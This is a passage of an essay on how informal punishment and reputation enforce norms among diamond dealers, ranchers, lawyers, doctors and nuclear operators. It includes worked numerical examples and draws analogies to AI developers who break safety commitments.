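The trade did not rely on reputation where misconduct was hard to detect. A broker could tell a seller that a buyer had offered $400 a carat when the real offer was $500, and keep the difference. To prevent this, the buyer wrote the offer on an envelope containing the stone and signed across the seal. The largest stones usually went to public auction, partly because a single breach involving one of them might earn more than a good reputation was worth.

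The club also failed when it tried to punish conduct that people in the market did not mind. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for disparaging the trade in the press. Bernstein says the real reason was that the club opposed the price list he published. Rapaport had not cheated anyone, and the club could not drive him out of the industry. It later readmitted him, and he became one of its arbitrators. Similarly, customers who would leave a developer for overcharging them may not leave it for breaking a safety commitment.

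The diamond trade is weaker evidence about contextual breaches than its fame suggests. The most common breach was failing to pay an agreed sum on an agreed date, which is easy to prove. The trade also didn't rely on gossip alone, because arbitrators held hearings, though they published no findings of fact.

Later scholars have questioned what the case shows about private enforcement in general. *Norms & Law* (2012) reassesses the research on private legal systems, which consists mainly of case studies of particular industries. Studies of systems that lasted reveal little about how often others fail, and Bernstein relied partly on what dealers said about their own trade. A rival explanation is that dealers avoid courts because diamonds are valuable and easy to hide, so a court can do little about a buyer who disappears with them. Family firms and a shared religious community may then be much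 of what deters dealers from fleeing, because a dealer who fled would lose those as well. If so, exclusion would be a weaker threat in a professional association without such ties. Bernstein expected the ties to matter less as dealers spread around the world and exchanged information by fax and computer, but this change was still under way when she wrote.

### Cattle ranchers in Shasta County

*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986) describes informal punishment without a club or arbitrators. Ellickson interviewed 73 people in rural northern California, including ranchers, farmers, judges and insurance adjusters, about cattle that strayed onto other people's land. In some parts of Shasta County the law made the owner pay for any damage, but in most parts it generally did not unless the victim had put up a proper fence. The legal difference had little effect on how people behaved. Nearly everyone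 thought owners should control their animals wherever they lived, and in most years nobody in the county sued over a trespass.

A stray cow, like an unpaid debt, is easy to trace to the person responsible, because it usually carries its owner's brand. The owner's response is also easy to judge. A good neighbour fetches the animal quickly and apologises, and the victim overlooks minor damage.

Ellickson stresses that these neighbours also depended on one another for water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, and expected to do so for years. They kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom, so a farmer could tolerate damage from a rancher's cattle if the rancher had helped in other ways. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to the cattle of a rancher Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He refused Ellis's offer to replace the hay, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

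If a cattle owner kept offending, the neighbours began with gossip. It usually worked, especially on families who had lived in the area for generations and planned to stay. One resident received an apology after telling others that a cattleman had been rude when collecting his animals. If gossip failed, a victim might drive the cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot them. Some people also complained to county officials. Victims rarely claimed money, and they sued even less often.

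Gossip had no effect on Ellis, a large rancher who let his herds roam. His neighbours guessed that he would care more about the opinion of other large ranchers, so they complained to the Shasta County Cattlemen's Association, but this also failed. The association's president explained that Ellis had not been in the county very long, though he had been there for ten years. One neighbour then took legal action and won a settlement, in which Ellis's insurer paid $300 in damages and $100 towards the neighbour's lawyer's fees. An AI developer is in much the same position as Ellis if its investors and customers do not care what safety researchers think of it.

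The county also provides a small example of a contextual breach. Tom Hailey found Curtis McCall's cattle on his land, and McCall behaved as if they had wandered in. Hailey later found a block of salt there, of the kind ranchers put out for their herds, and concluded that McCall had brought the animals in deliberately and lied about it. The salt was good evidence of intent, which Hailey recognized because he knew how ranchers work. But he consulted a lawyer and obtained a small payment instead of relying on gossip to punish McCall.

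Informal punishment in Shasta County could also be brutal. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill trespassing animals, which would have been a crime, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot cattle. Nobody checked beforehand whether the victim of the trespass had the facts right or whether the punishment was proportionate. The legal scholar Bradley Wendel has raised the same danger about informal punishment among lawyers.

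### Why very rare and very common breaches do little damage to a reputation

If everyone can see who misbehaves, misconduct should carry the most stigma when it is rare, because only the least conscientious people then do it. "Honour-stigma" models, such as the one in Bénabou and Tirole's *Laws and Norms* (2025), usually imply this. But Fluet and Mungan's *Laws and Norms with (Un)Observable Actions* (2020) shows that the reverse can hold when people have only noisy signals of what others did. Norms then give people little incentive to behave well if misconduct is either very rare or very common, because the signals barely change what anyone believes.

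Suppose outsiders hear a bad report about 80% of the companies that break a promise and 10% of those that keep it. Outsiders can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a company broke its promise, both when they hear a report and when they don't. A breach makes a report 70 percentage points more likely, so it raises the average suspicion a company faces by 0.7 times the difference between those two probabilities.

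| Share of companies believed to break the promise | Suspicion after a report | Suspicion without a report | Average increase in suspicion from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% | 5 points |
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 49 points |
| 99% | 99.9% | 96% | 3 points |

When outsiders think that almost every company keeps the promise, they attribute most reports of a breach to error. If they instead think that almost every company breaks it, they learn nothing new from a report and give hardly any credit to a company that behaves well. A developer accused of a breach may therefore benefit if people believe that all its competitors do the same. *On social norms and beliefs* (Garcia and Wei, 2021) similarly finds that imperfect information makes the expected social sanction lowest when most people obey. A norm that depends only on reputation may therefore weaken as more companies follow it.

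For a breach that outsiders seldom see, the effect is much smaller still. Suppose outsiders receive reports about only 5% of the companies that secretly train on their models' reasoning, and about 1% of those that do not. If outsiders think half of all companies do this, a breach raises their suspicion of the company by an average of only 1.4 percentage points. If they think 1% do, the average rise is about 0.15 points. A company's engineers may have much better information, so a breach that barely affects its public reputation can still lead a manager's team to lose respect for her.

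Legal findings can supply some of the information that observers lack. In *Social Norms and Legal Design*, Deffains and Fluet (2015) model conduct that others can observe only vaguely, and note that convictions give those observers hard evidence. A finding of fault is especially informative because it rules out an acceptable reason for the harm. A ruling that a developer knowingly misdescribed its tests would therefore hurt its reputation more than a penalty imposed regardless of blame.

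Becker's idea was to make up for rare punishment with large fines. *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions* (Fluet and Mungan, 2020) complicates this by arguing that a lower chance of punishment also reduces the reputational loss that punishment brings. If the state catches very few offenders, many unpunished companies are guilty too, so a clean record means little and being punished does less to set a company apart.

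### Graduated penalties and ways back

When accusations are sometimes wrong, a milder penalty is often better than the harshest one. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) models members who lose reputation after a bad report, and finds that a milder penalty leaves the group better off if it still sustains the norm. An offender might lose a few reputation levels and earn them back, instead of dropping to the bottom. *Social Norm Design for Information Exchange Systems with Limited Observations* (2012) proves that the mildest possible punishment is best in two cases where members know little about one another's reputations. Both models concern online exchanges, where a typical breach is a failure to help another user, so they do not show that mild penalties would deter a breach worth millions of dollars.

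The diamond dealers' arbitrators used suspension more often than expulsion. Bernstein explains that an expelled dealer, with nothing left to lose, might fight the club in court, whereas a suspended dealer still has a reason to cooperate. The club sometimes readmitted bankrupt members who had arranged to repay everything they owed. Expelled members could reapply after two years, but the club did not routinely readmit them.

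A way back can also encourage confession. Return to the group in which good standing is worth 20, a breach gains 10 and nobody is expelled by mistake, and suppose that it discovers and expels 60% of offenders who stay silent. Silence then costs an offender 10.8 on average. If the group instead suspends those who confess, the length of the suspension matters a great deal:

| Suspension after confessing | Cost to the offender | Result |
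|---|---|---|
| 7 periods | 9.4 | The breach pays, even after confessing |
| 8 periods | 10.3 | The breach doesn't pay, and confessing costs less than silence |
| 9 periods | 11.0 | The breach doesn't pay, but silence costs less than confessing |

If members who confess are suspended for eight periods, nobody gains from a deliberate breach, and someone who has committed one by accident or in a weak moment does better to admit it. The range of suspensions that achieve both is narrow because the group catches only slightly more offenders than it needs to. If it caught only 30% of them, an offender who stayed silent would lose 5.4 on average, and no penalty the group could impose would deter the breach. It could still learn about breaches it would otherwise miss by offering a three-period suspension, under which an offender who confessed would lose 4.9.

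This is a reason to treat a developer that reports its own training error more gently than one whose error an outsider uncovers. The diamond club went further by keeping a dispute secret if the loser paid promptly, which gave dealers a strong reason to settle. But secrecy kept other dealers from learning what the arbitrators considered wrong. In one case, the arbitrators imposed a very small fine on a dealer who sold a stone whose flaws had been hidden by a new treatment, because the dealer could not have been expected to know about the treatment. They intended to impose much heavier fines in future, but published no opinion saying so.

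Leniency also encourages partial confessions. A developer might admit to a small leak hoping that nobody will look for a larger one, so critics have good reason to forgive only what the developer has disclosed.

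## What studies of lawyers found

American lawyers who misbehave can lose their licence to practise or the trust of judges and other lawyers. Researchers have studied both kinds of punishment for decades. Some of their most useful work concerns discovery, the exchange of evidence before a civil trial, where misconduct is often hard to prove.

### Abuse of discovery

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other, send it written questions, and question witnesses under oath in depositions. Some lawyers abuse these powers by demanding far more than the case requires, which can make a suit too expensive for the other side to continue. Others withhold documents that the other side has a right to see.

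Both kinds of abuse are usually contextual breaches. A demand for ten years of email may be harassment, or it may be the only way to find one important message. A lawyer who rejects such a demand as too broad may be obstructing the case or may be right.

In the mid-1990s the American Bar Association sponsored a project on such grey areas. Its researchers held long discussions with 19 litigators from leading firms in two cities, who mostly defended large companies. A year later they spoke to ten judges, 16 plaintiffs' lawyers who sued such companies, and 16 in-house counsel employed by companies.

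Gordon (1998), in *The Ethical Worlds of Large-Firm Litigators*, reports seven ways the litigators said they might find out whether a client had prepared a document for a lawsuit, which could entitle the client to keep it secret. For example, a lawyer could ask an open question, ask a leading question that invited the convenient answer, or explain the legal effect of each answer and leave the client to decide whether to be truthful. In each case, the other side might see only a claim that the document was privileged, and the conversation behind that claim would normally be confidential too.

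Withholding documents can also look like a careful reading of the request. Plaintiffs' lawyers complained that when they asked for "letters", the defence would leave out "memoranda", and that they had to request the same documents six or seven times. Some believed they rarely got more than 30% of the relevant documents, even after years of trying. This figure was a guess, since they had not seen the rest.

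Judges could punish such tactics but seldom did. One judge said a request for sanctions starts "a litigation within the litigation". State judges expected appeal courts to overturn any sanctions they imposed, and those who faced re-election were wary of offending powerful associations of lawyers. In *Fisons*, a 1993 case about deceptive answers to discovery requests, the trial judge refused to impose sanctions, and Washington State's highest court reversed that decision.

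It is unclear how common discovery abuse is. The judges thought it pervasive, but the litigators at first called it rare. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) argues that critics often misunderstand discovery and treat it unfairly. Schaefer, a legal scholar, believes that many lawyers still abuse the rules on documents and that most of them see nothing wrong in what they do. If so, they will feel no guilt, and it will be hard to prove that they meant to cheat.

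### Informal punishment among lawyers

In *Rediscovering Discovery Ethics* (1996), Wendel argued that a lawyer's duty to fight for the client does not apply with full force to discovery, because lawyers are also officers of the court. In *Nonlegal Regulation of the Legal Profession* (2001), Wendel examined how lawyers informally punish one another for unethical conduct. Wendel returned to the subject in *Regulation of Lawyers Without the Code, the Rules, or the Restatement* (2003), which dealt with honour and shame in discovery.

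A lawyer who believes an opponent has hidden documents can refuse to reschedule a deposition, insist on having every promise in writing, and warn colleagues. According to Wendel, such punishments can be quick and inexpensive because no agency has to gather evidence. The lawyer imposing them already has the file and knows what an honest answer to a routine request looks like. Nobody has to write the norm down as a precise disciplinary rule, which would be difficult for conduct that depends so much on context.

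Wendel also sees dangers, and the ABA project provides examples of several. One is that a profession without outside checks can develop bad norms and be slow to change them. Suchman (1998), in *Working Without a Net*, found that the litigators largely agreed about what was acceptable in a deposition. They strongly condemned telling a witness to lie, but they considered it a moral duty to confer with their own witness during breaks, even where court rules forbade it. Colleagues with that view would be unlikely to shun a lawyer for breaking the rule.

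Lawyers can also use informal punishment against less powerful groups, who may have no outside authority to appeal to. Wendel notes in *If Lifelong Learning is the Solution, What is the Problem?* that elite lawyers can use civility codes against lawyers with unpopular clients. The large-firm litigators complained about incivility more than almost anything else, and blamed it on small firms and on partners recruited from other firms, among others. Judges and plaintiffs' lawyers were much less preoccupied with it. Suchman suspected that large-firm lawyers easily mistook colleagues who shared their manners for ethical ones. When other litigators regretted the loss of old ties within the profession, some of the women replied that those ties had excluded them.

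Informal punishment can also start feuds, because the target can retaliate. Several litigators told Gordon that they began each case cooperatively but responded in kind to aggression. Two lawyers who both follow this policy can still get into a long fight if one mistakes an honest oversight for a trick, since each will then believe the other started it.

Informal punishment is also hard to apply in large cities, where lawyers may never meet the same opponent twice. Publicity can partly make up for this. *Benchslaps* (Mastrosimone, 2017) describes a growing practice of judges publicly shaming lawyers in written decisions, which legal blogs then celebrate. This can damage a lawyer's reputation among people who have never dealt with them, but Mastrosimone has serious concerns about using embarrassing and belittling decisions as punishment.

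Wendel would leave some kinds of conduct to informal punishment by local communities of lawyers, and other kinds to formal regulation.

### What disciplinary figures measure

State agencies discipline American lawyers, usually after a client files a grievance. *How and Why Do Lawyers Misbehave?* (Mather, 2011) cites an analysis of 2006 data by HALT, a legal reform group. The average state agency investigated 58% of grievances, and 7.8% of investigations led to public discipline, such as censure, suspension or disbarment. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 4.5% of grievances led to public discipline.

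The other 95% were not necessarily groundless. Agencies refer some grievances elsewhere and resolve others informally or with a private warning. Some presumably fail only for lack of proof.

The number of grievances is also a poor guide to misconduct. A client has little reason to complain about a lawyer who hid documents on the client's behalf, because the victim is the opposing party. A company unhappy with its law firm can demand a lower fee or hire another firm instead of filing a grievance. Large firms usually deal with misconduct privately to avoid embarrassment.

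Suppose that lawyers in small practices and lawyers in large firms each commit 1,000 serious breaches a year, and that clients report 20% of those in small practices and 1% of those in large firms. At the average rates for 2006, about nine breaches in small practices would lead to public discipline, and fewer than one in large firms. Small practices would look 20 times worse in the discipline records, although both groups committed the same number of serious breaches.

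Agencies also pursue some kinds of case more readily than others. In Illinois in 2004, criminal and family cases produced the most investigations, but injury claims and real estate produced the most formal charges. Mather also cites a study of Canadian lawyers, which found that agencies were more likely to prosecute financial harm to clients and misuse of trust accounts, where lawyers keep clients' money. Bank records probably make such offences easier to prove. In *Place-Based Versus Practice-Based Norms for American Lawyers*, Moliterno cites a study in which lawyers said that fear of discipline makes them careful with trust accounts. On fees, which agencies police much less, lawyers said they respond mainly to the market.

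Malpractice lawsuits are no better as a measure. Only 5% of malpractice claims in 2007 arose from criminal cases, but that may not be because defence lawyers are unusually careful. A convicted client who sues their lawyer essentially has to prove their own innocence.

### Divorce lawyers in New England

To study how lawyers' standards work in practice, Mather, Craig McEwen and Richard Maiman interviewed divorce lawyers in New England and analysed the records of more than 4,000 divorce cases in New Hampshire and Maine. They concluded that lawyers learn much of what counts as proper conduct from a community of practice, the group of lawyers they deal with and compare themselves to. Levin and Mather similarly argue in *Lawyers in Practice* that clients, colleagues and workplaces probably constrain lawyers more than official rules do.

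Most of the divorce lawyers prided themselves on being "reasonable", which meant negotiating cooperatively and talking vengeful clients out of excessive demands. If persuasion failed, some would withdraw. The lawyers were more than twice as likely to say they would leave a client who demanded too much as one who wanted to accept too little. A lawyer who pressed excessive demands in court risked the disapproval of judges and other lawyers and a reputation for being unreasonable.

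Sixty percent of the lawyers said that if a client insisted on accepting too little, they would write a letter recording that the client had rejected their advice. The letter would protect the lawyer if the client later sued. Lawyers who spent at least three quarters of their time on family law were twice as likely to mention such letters as those who spent less than a quarter on it. The specialists had probably heard more stories from colleagues about clients who regretted a settlement.

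But many lawyers who handled divorces hardly belonged to this community. Over four years, 66% of the lawyers in the New Hampshire records and 55% of those in Maine appeared in only one or two divorce cases. The busiest 20% took part in 56% of the cases in New Hampshire and 65% in Maine. The researchers sampled only some counties, so some of the occasional lawyers may have had more cases in neighbouring ones. Mather suspects that lawyers attract more grievances when they work in an unfamiliar field because they don't know its pitfalls, but she calls this a hunch and notes that data are hard to obtain.

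Clients who disliked the cooperative approach could also find lawyers who did not take it. A small group of specialists admitted to being more litigious and more willing to do whatever the client wanted. Clients who left their first lawyer were more likely to end up with one of them. Many experienced lawyers treated a client's earlier change of lawyer as a warning sign.

### How lawyers rate their opponents

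Surveys between 1980 and 2006 asked University of Michigan law graduates whether the lawyers they dealt with outside their own office were "highly ethical in their conduct". Of 6,108 graduates who had left law school 15, 25 or 35 years earlier, 59% agreed. At least 66% agreed in energy, banking, securities, real property, employee benefits and estates, compared with at most 52% in labour relations, criminal law, insurance, immigration and civil rights. Levin and Mather report a similar pattern in a partly overlapping sample of 5,892 graduates, 57.1% of whom agreed.

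Mather argues that if misconduct came mainly from bad character, it should be spread more evenly across fields, so working conditions probably matter too. But the survey is weak evidence for this. It covered graduates of one elite law school and did not define "ethical". The fields with the best ratings mostly involve giving advice and arranging deals, where lawyers see less of one another's conduct. The fields with the worst ratings involve more conflict, and a lawyer who has just lost a case may not judge the winner fairly.

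Another survey gave a very different result for civil rights law. In 1995, John Heinz and colleagues surveyed professors and legal researchers in Chicago, who rated civil rights among the most ethical fields of practice. By contrast, Michigan graduates who worked in civil rights and discrimination law gave their peers the lowest rating of any field. The surveys defined fields differently, so their results aren't exactly comparable. But the Chicago ranking hardly changed between 1975 and 1995, with a correlation of 0.90, so a field's reputation among outsiders can apparently stay stable for decades even if the people who work in it would disagree.

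### Why large firms had little control over their lawyers

Suchman found that large law firms had remarkably weak formal controls, despite their money, training programmes and ethics committees. They rarely evaluated their lawyers' ethics and had few ways to factor ethics into pay or promotion. Partners disliked the idea of supervising one another, and one asked whether the firm was supposed to have "deposition police". A junior lawyer who had worked at two firms could not say where to report a problem in either.

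The firms relied largely on outsiders to alert them to misconduct. Because judges seldom punished discovery abuse, a lack of complaints was little evidence that a firm's lawyers were behaving well.

Associates thought aggression would help their careers. One believed that some mid-level partners saw courtesy towards opponents as weakness. Another told Gordon that after he raised an ethical question, a partner described him as "argumentative" in an evaluation. Associates also learned by copying. When one first had to answer written questions from the other side, the associate looked up colleagues' old answers and found a standard response that objected to everything.

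*Ethics in Large Law Firms* (Kirkland, 2005) examines how ethical standards work when partners disagree about them. According to Mather's summary, associates learn to follow the norms of whichever partner or group they are working for, and the best associates move easily between them. The same associate may therefore be scrupulous in one case and evasive in the next. In Suchman's study, one associate said on the first weekend of discussions that she routinely began discovery by offering to avoid hardball tactics. On the second weekend, she said she had no qualms about diverting a deposition with unwarranted objections.

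These lawyers did feel shame. One senior partner blushed deeply while describing a step "over the line" taken out of youthful arrogance more than thirty years earlier. But the litigators also felt a moral duty to fight hard for their clients, so they saw too much caution as a failing too.

Many lawyers assumed that sharp practice never works out in the end, even when they could not say what would punish it. Suchman thinks this belief tends to lower standards. When a doubtful tactic succeeds, lawyers who are sure that real misconduct is always punished may decide the tactic was acceptable, much as the shuttle engineers came to accept damaged O-rings.

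The researchers interviewed only nineteen litigators and did not observe them at work. The participants' belief that standards had fallen may partly reflect nostalgia, since judges and large-firm litigators, who complained the most, had held the highest positions in the profession before the market for legal services changed. The interviews are about thirty years old, but research on large corporate firms since 2015 has found a similar lack of interest in ethics and little leadership on it from partners.

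### How a lawyer's reputation can help hostile clients cooperate

Gilson and Mnookin, in *Disputing Through Agents*, suggested that clients who do not trust each other may be able to cooperate by hiring lawyers with a reputation for cooperation, although people often blame lawyers for making disputes worse.

Suppose that each side in a lawsuit can either share documents freely or obstruct. If both share, each loses $100,000. If both obstruct, each loses $300,000. If only one obstructs, it gains an advantage and loses nothing, while the other loses $400,000. Each side is $100,000 better off obstructing, whatever the other does, so both obstruct and each loses $300,000 instead of $100,000.

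Now suppose both sides hire lawyers known for cooperation, and this reputation is worth $150,000 in future business to each lawyer. A client would gain only $100,000 by obstructing, so it could not profitably pay its lawyer enough to risk the reputation. It could switch to a more aggressive lawyer, but the other side would notice and could prepare for a fight. For a similar reason, the divorce lawyers were wary of clients who had changed lawyers. Croson and Mnookin (1997) tested the idea experimentally in *Does Disputing through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, and the results were consistent with it.

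The arrangement is much weaker when cheating is hard to detect. If the other side has only a 10% chance of discovering the obstruction, the lawyer's expected loss falls to $15,000, which the client can easily pay. A lawyer's reputation should therefore do more to prevent broken promises about dates, which an opponent sees at once, than to prevent the concealment of a document the opponent does not know exists.

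A reputation for cooperation also has to attract clients. One in-house lawyer in the ABA project cared about handling each case cheaply and not about the law firm's reputation. An associate told Gordon that there was no market for ethical practice. If most clients think this way, the lawyer's reputation may be worth far less than $150,000.

### Client pressure, group size and specialisation

Divorce lawyers and corporate litigators both complained about unreasonable clients. Mather concludes that colleagues in divorce practice supported a lawyer who resisted a client's excessive demands, whereas those in corporate litigation encouraged the lawyer to carry out the client's wishes. Money probably explains much of the difference. A divorce lawyer with 50 similar clients loses about 2% of the year's income by turning one away, but a partner who gets 40% of their business from one company might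 not last at the firm without that client.

Large companies had also become more willing to move their work between firms, which made it riskier for lawyers to refuse them. In *Cooperation and Litigation*, Marcus (2013) thinks American litigators may be less cooperative than ever, and notes that some people attribute this partly to the power of clients. Courts can relieve some of the pressure from clients. Judges in the ABA project said lawyers found it easier to hand over documents when they could tell the client that a judge had ordered it.

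Cheating an opponent is riskier in a small group of lawyers, because the two will probably meet again. If 20 lawyers handle all the cases in an area and each case pairs two of them at random, a lawyer has a 93% chance of facing the same opponent again within their next 50 cases. In a group of 2,000, the chance is 2.5%.

Most of the evidence on group size is lawyers' impressions. A 2002 article in the Oregon State Bar's *Bulletin* reported fewer aggressive tactics in small communities, where using them would be "professional suicide". It warned that Oregon, which then had 13,000 lawyers, might soon have too many for this to work. Gordon's litigators also thought that cooperation had survived better in small towns and in very specialised fields, such as corporate law in Delaware. Levin and Mather cite Joel Handler's 1960s research in a middle-sized Midwestern city, which found that continuing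 relationships strongly affected lawyers' conduct.

Specialisation can create a small group within a large city, because the same few lawyers keep meeting. Specialists are also well placed to recognise a contextual breach, but they may share bad norms. Mather discusses Richard Abel's study of seven New York lawyers who had faced disciplinary proceedings. Several had learned sloppy or shady habits from others in their field, including kickbacks to speed up settlements in injury claims.

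In *Lawyers and the New Institutionalism*, Tremblay and McMorrow (2012) likewise argue that informal norms sometimes support the formal rules and sometimes replace them. Many litigators in the ABA project knew that court rules forbade objections that coached a witness during a deposition, but they saw such objections as part of the job. A lawyer who strictly obeyed the court's rules might have lost these colleagues' respect.

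## What studies of doctors and hazardous industries found

Surgeons, like litigators, judge one another largely by standards that are not written in any disciplinary code. The sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months watching how surgeons at an American teaching hospital dealt with trainees' mistakes. In *Forgive and Remember* (1979), he reported that they could forgive even serious errors of technique if the trainee remembered them and never repeated them, but were much harder on dishonesty and carelessness.

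### Errors that surgeons forgave

The Association for Academic Surgery's *Quasi-Normative Error* lists the four kinds of error that Bosk distinguished. A technical error is a failure of skill, such as a stitch that comes loose. A judgemental error is a bad decision, such as operating too late. A normative error is a failure to show the honesty and diligence that surgeons expect of every trainee, such as reporting a test result without looking it up. A quasi-normative error goes against one senior surgeon's personal preferences, for example about how to close a wound.

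Senior surgeons had a practical reason to treat normative errors as the worst. They could not be at every bedside, so they relied on what trainees told them. A false report cast doubt on everything the trainee had said before, while a loose stitch was evidence about only one operation. Forgiving honest mistakes also gave trainees a reason to admit them while the patient could still be helped.

Telling clumsiness from carelessness depends on context. A stitch can come loose because a trainee is still learning or was in a hurry to leave. The notes of the operation will look the same either way, but a surgeon at the table can often tell which it was.

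However, these surgeons were judging subordinates, whom they saw daily and whose careers they controlled. Eliot Freidson, another sociologist, found much weaker discipline among doctors of equal rank when he and Buford Rhea studied physicians at a large American clinic in the early 1960s. A doctor who lost confidence in a colleague might speak to the colleague privately. If that failed, the doctor usually did little more than stop sending them patients, which protected the doctor's own patients but not anyone else's.

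In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), Freidson argued that such avoidance can make matters worse. A doctor whom careful colleagues avoid ends up working alone or with less careful ones, so the people best able to recognise bad work no longer see it.

### How often doctors report a dangerous colleague

Nearly all American doctors accept a duty to report colleagues who are incompetent, or whose work suffers from illness, drink or drugs, but many do not act on it. Eric Campbell and colleagues wrote to 3,504 doctors in 2003 and 2004 and received 1,662 replies, according to KFF Health News' *Physicians Often Do Not Follow Professional Standards, Study Finds*. The Commonwealth Fund's *In the Literature* reports that 96% of respondents agreed that doctors should report such colleagues, but 45% of those who had known of one had failed to report at least once.

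In *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010), DesRoches, Rao and colleagues described a second survey, which 1,891 doctors completed in 2009. This time 64% completely agreed that doctors should report all such colleagues. Seventeen percent (309 doctors) had known of such a colleague at their own workplace in the previous three years, and 67% of them had reported the most recent case.

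The surveys asked different questions, which may explain why support for the duty to report seems to have fallen sharply while reporting improved. The later survey's 64% support figure excludes doctors who agreed only "somewhat". The earlier survey counted any failure to report, whereas the later one asked about the latest case. If a doctor has a one-in-three chance of staying silent in each case, the chance of staying silent at least once is 33% after one case and 56% after two. Campbell's 45%, the earlier survey's figure, lies between these, so doctors may have behaved much the same in both periods.

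Of the 309 doctors, 19% said they had not reported a colleague because they believed someone else was dealing with the problem, which was the most common reason. Another 15% thought nothing would happen if they reported, 12% feared retribution, 10% did not think it was their responsibility, and 9% thought the colleague would be punished too harshly. These percentages look low partly because the 309 include doctors who had reported every case they knew of.

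Game theorists call the first of these problems the volunteer's dilemma, in which having more witnesses can make it more likely that nobody reports. Suppose each doctor who knows of a dangerous colleague loses 1 unit by reporting and 10 units if nobody reports. A doctor is indifferent between reporting and waiting when there is a 10% chance that none of the others will report. With two witnesses, each must therefore stay silent 10% of the time, and the chance that neither reports is 1%. With ten, each must stay silent 77% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports rises to 7.7%.

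But the survey suggests that other things mattered more. Doctors in hospitals have many colleagues who might report instead, yet 76% of those who knew of a case had reported it, compared with 44% of those who practised alone or with one partner. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know how to report, or may fear offending the doctors who send them patients. Among doctors who knew of a case, 45% of those trained abroad had reported it, compared with 73% of those trained in the United States.

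Both surveys probably overstate how often doctors report. Campbell acknowledged to PsychiatryOnline that people tend to exaggerate their support for respectable attitudes and hide conduct that falls short of them. But some of the silence may have been justified, for example if a doctor's only evidence was one odd decision and a bad feeling. A commentary in NEJM Clinician points out that incompetence is not always clear-cut in medicine, and the researchers could not check whether the colleagues were incompetent.

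### Passing on complaints without proving them

A doctor with that little evidence could hardly start a formal case, but might be willing to have someone mention the matter to the colleague. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee built a reporting system around this smaller step, which Webb, Dmochowski and colleagues (2016) describe in *Using Coworker Observations to Promote Accountability for Disrespectful and Unsafe Behaviors*.

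In one example, a hospital has had too many infections after surgery and asks surgeons to change gown and gloves at set points during an operation. One surgeon refuses when a colleague reminds him, and a nurse files a report online. A risk manager reads each report within two hours and sends allegations of crime, discrimination or other egregious conduct to investigators. Nobody investigates the rest. A trained colleague of the surgeon receives the report within one working day and tells him about it in private, normally within the next five working days. The colleague does not say whether the report is right and only asks him to think about it.

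The response becomes firmer if reports accumulate:

| Reports about one doctor | Response |
|---|---|
| First and second | A trained colleague passes on each report in private |
| Third within three years | A senior colleague, usually the head of department, presents all the reports and compares their number with other doctors' |
| Any after that | Senior leaders may impose a written plan, which can include a medical examination |
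| No improvement | The hospital may take disciplinary action |

This procedure can work on weak evidence because its first penalty is mild. A wrongly accused doctor loses a few minutes and may worry about the accusation. Repeated reports also strengthen the evidence before the consequences become serious, as long as they do not all come from one nurse with a grudge.

From 2012 to 2014, staff filed 344 reports about the hospital's 1,352 physicians. Eighty-five percent of the physicians had none, while 34 of them, or 3%, accounted for 42% of the reports. Webb and colleagues tracked for five months whether reports reached the physicians concerned, and found that the physicians' peers passed on 59 of 70. The peers held back the others because they found them inconsistent, petty or vague, or because the hospital was already fixing the underlying problem. Two physicians retaliated against the people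 who had reported them, and the hospital stepped in immediately. It found no reports made in bad faith.

By the end of 2014, the hospital had followed 17 physicians for at least a year after the meeting that a third report triggers. Twelve of them (71%) had received no further reports.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there was no comparison group. If reports arrive at random at an average of one a year, or three in three years, a doctor who has not changed has a 37% chance of a year without any. The doctors who reached three reports had probably also had some bad luck, so their usual rate may have been lower. If it was one report every two years, 61% of them, or about ten of the 17, would have had a clear year anyway. In the programme's favour, staff were filing more reports over time, so an unchanged doctor should have received slightly more than before. But with only 17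 doctors, the true share who would go a year without a report could be anywhere from about 44% to 90%.

Vanderbilt and two other medical centres later tried the method with nurses (Baldwin, Hanrahan and colleagues, *Implementation of Peer Messengers to Deliver Feedback*, 2023). Over three years their staff filed 590 reports, and colleagues delivered about three quarters of the messages. For another 15%, nobody knew whether the conversation had taken place, according to *Facilitators and Barriers*, a project at Vanderbilt. The vast majority of people correct their own behaviour, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Peer Feedback Prompts Professionalism Among Nurses* (2025), but the centre that runs the programme also did the research.

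The programme also deals mainly with conduct that is easy to notice. Nearly half of the behaviours in the nurses' reports involved unclear or disrespectful communication, and fewer than 7% involved medical care. A nurse who snaps at colleagues is seen doing it and gains little from it. A private conversation might do much less to change the behaviour of someone who benefits from a breach and hides it.

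### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and raise their standards. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considers INPO a surprising success of self-regulation. His title refers to the risk that another accident at any plant might have turned the public against all the companies.

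Companies have a selfish reason to care about a competitor's safety when an accident there would hurt them too. Suppose a serious accident at one weak plant would cost every other nuclear company $1 billion. Help that cuts the yearly chance of an accident there from 0.3% to 0.2% is then worth $1 million a year to each of them, or $25 million in total if there are 25. Each would still prefer the others to pay, but INPO solves this by charging members according to how many reactors they own. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor.

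The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked in 2010. INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing their report. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so its inspectors knew as much as the people they inspected. It discouraged checklists and examined how people actually worked, including how operators handled simulated emergencies. Inspectors like these can recognise contextual breaches, such as when a maintenance team completes every form but has stopped asking why a valve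 keeps sticking.

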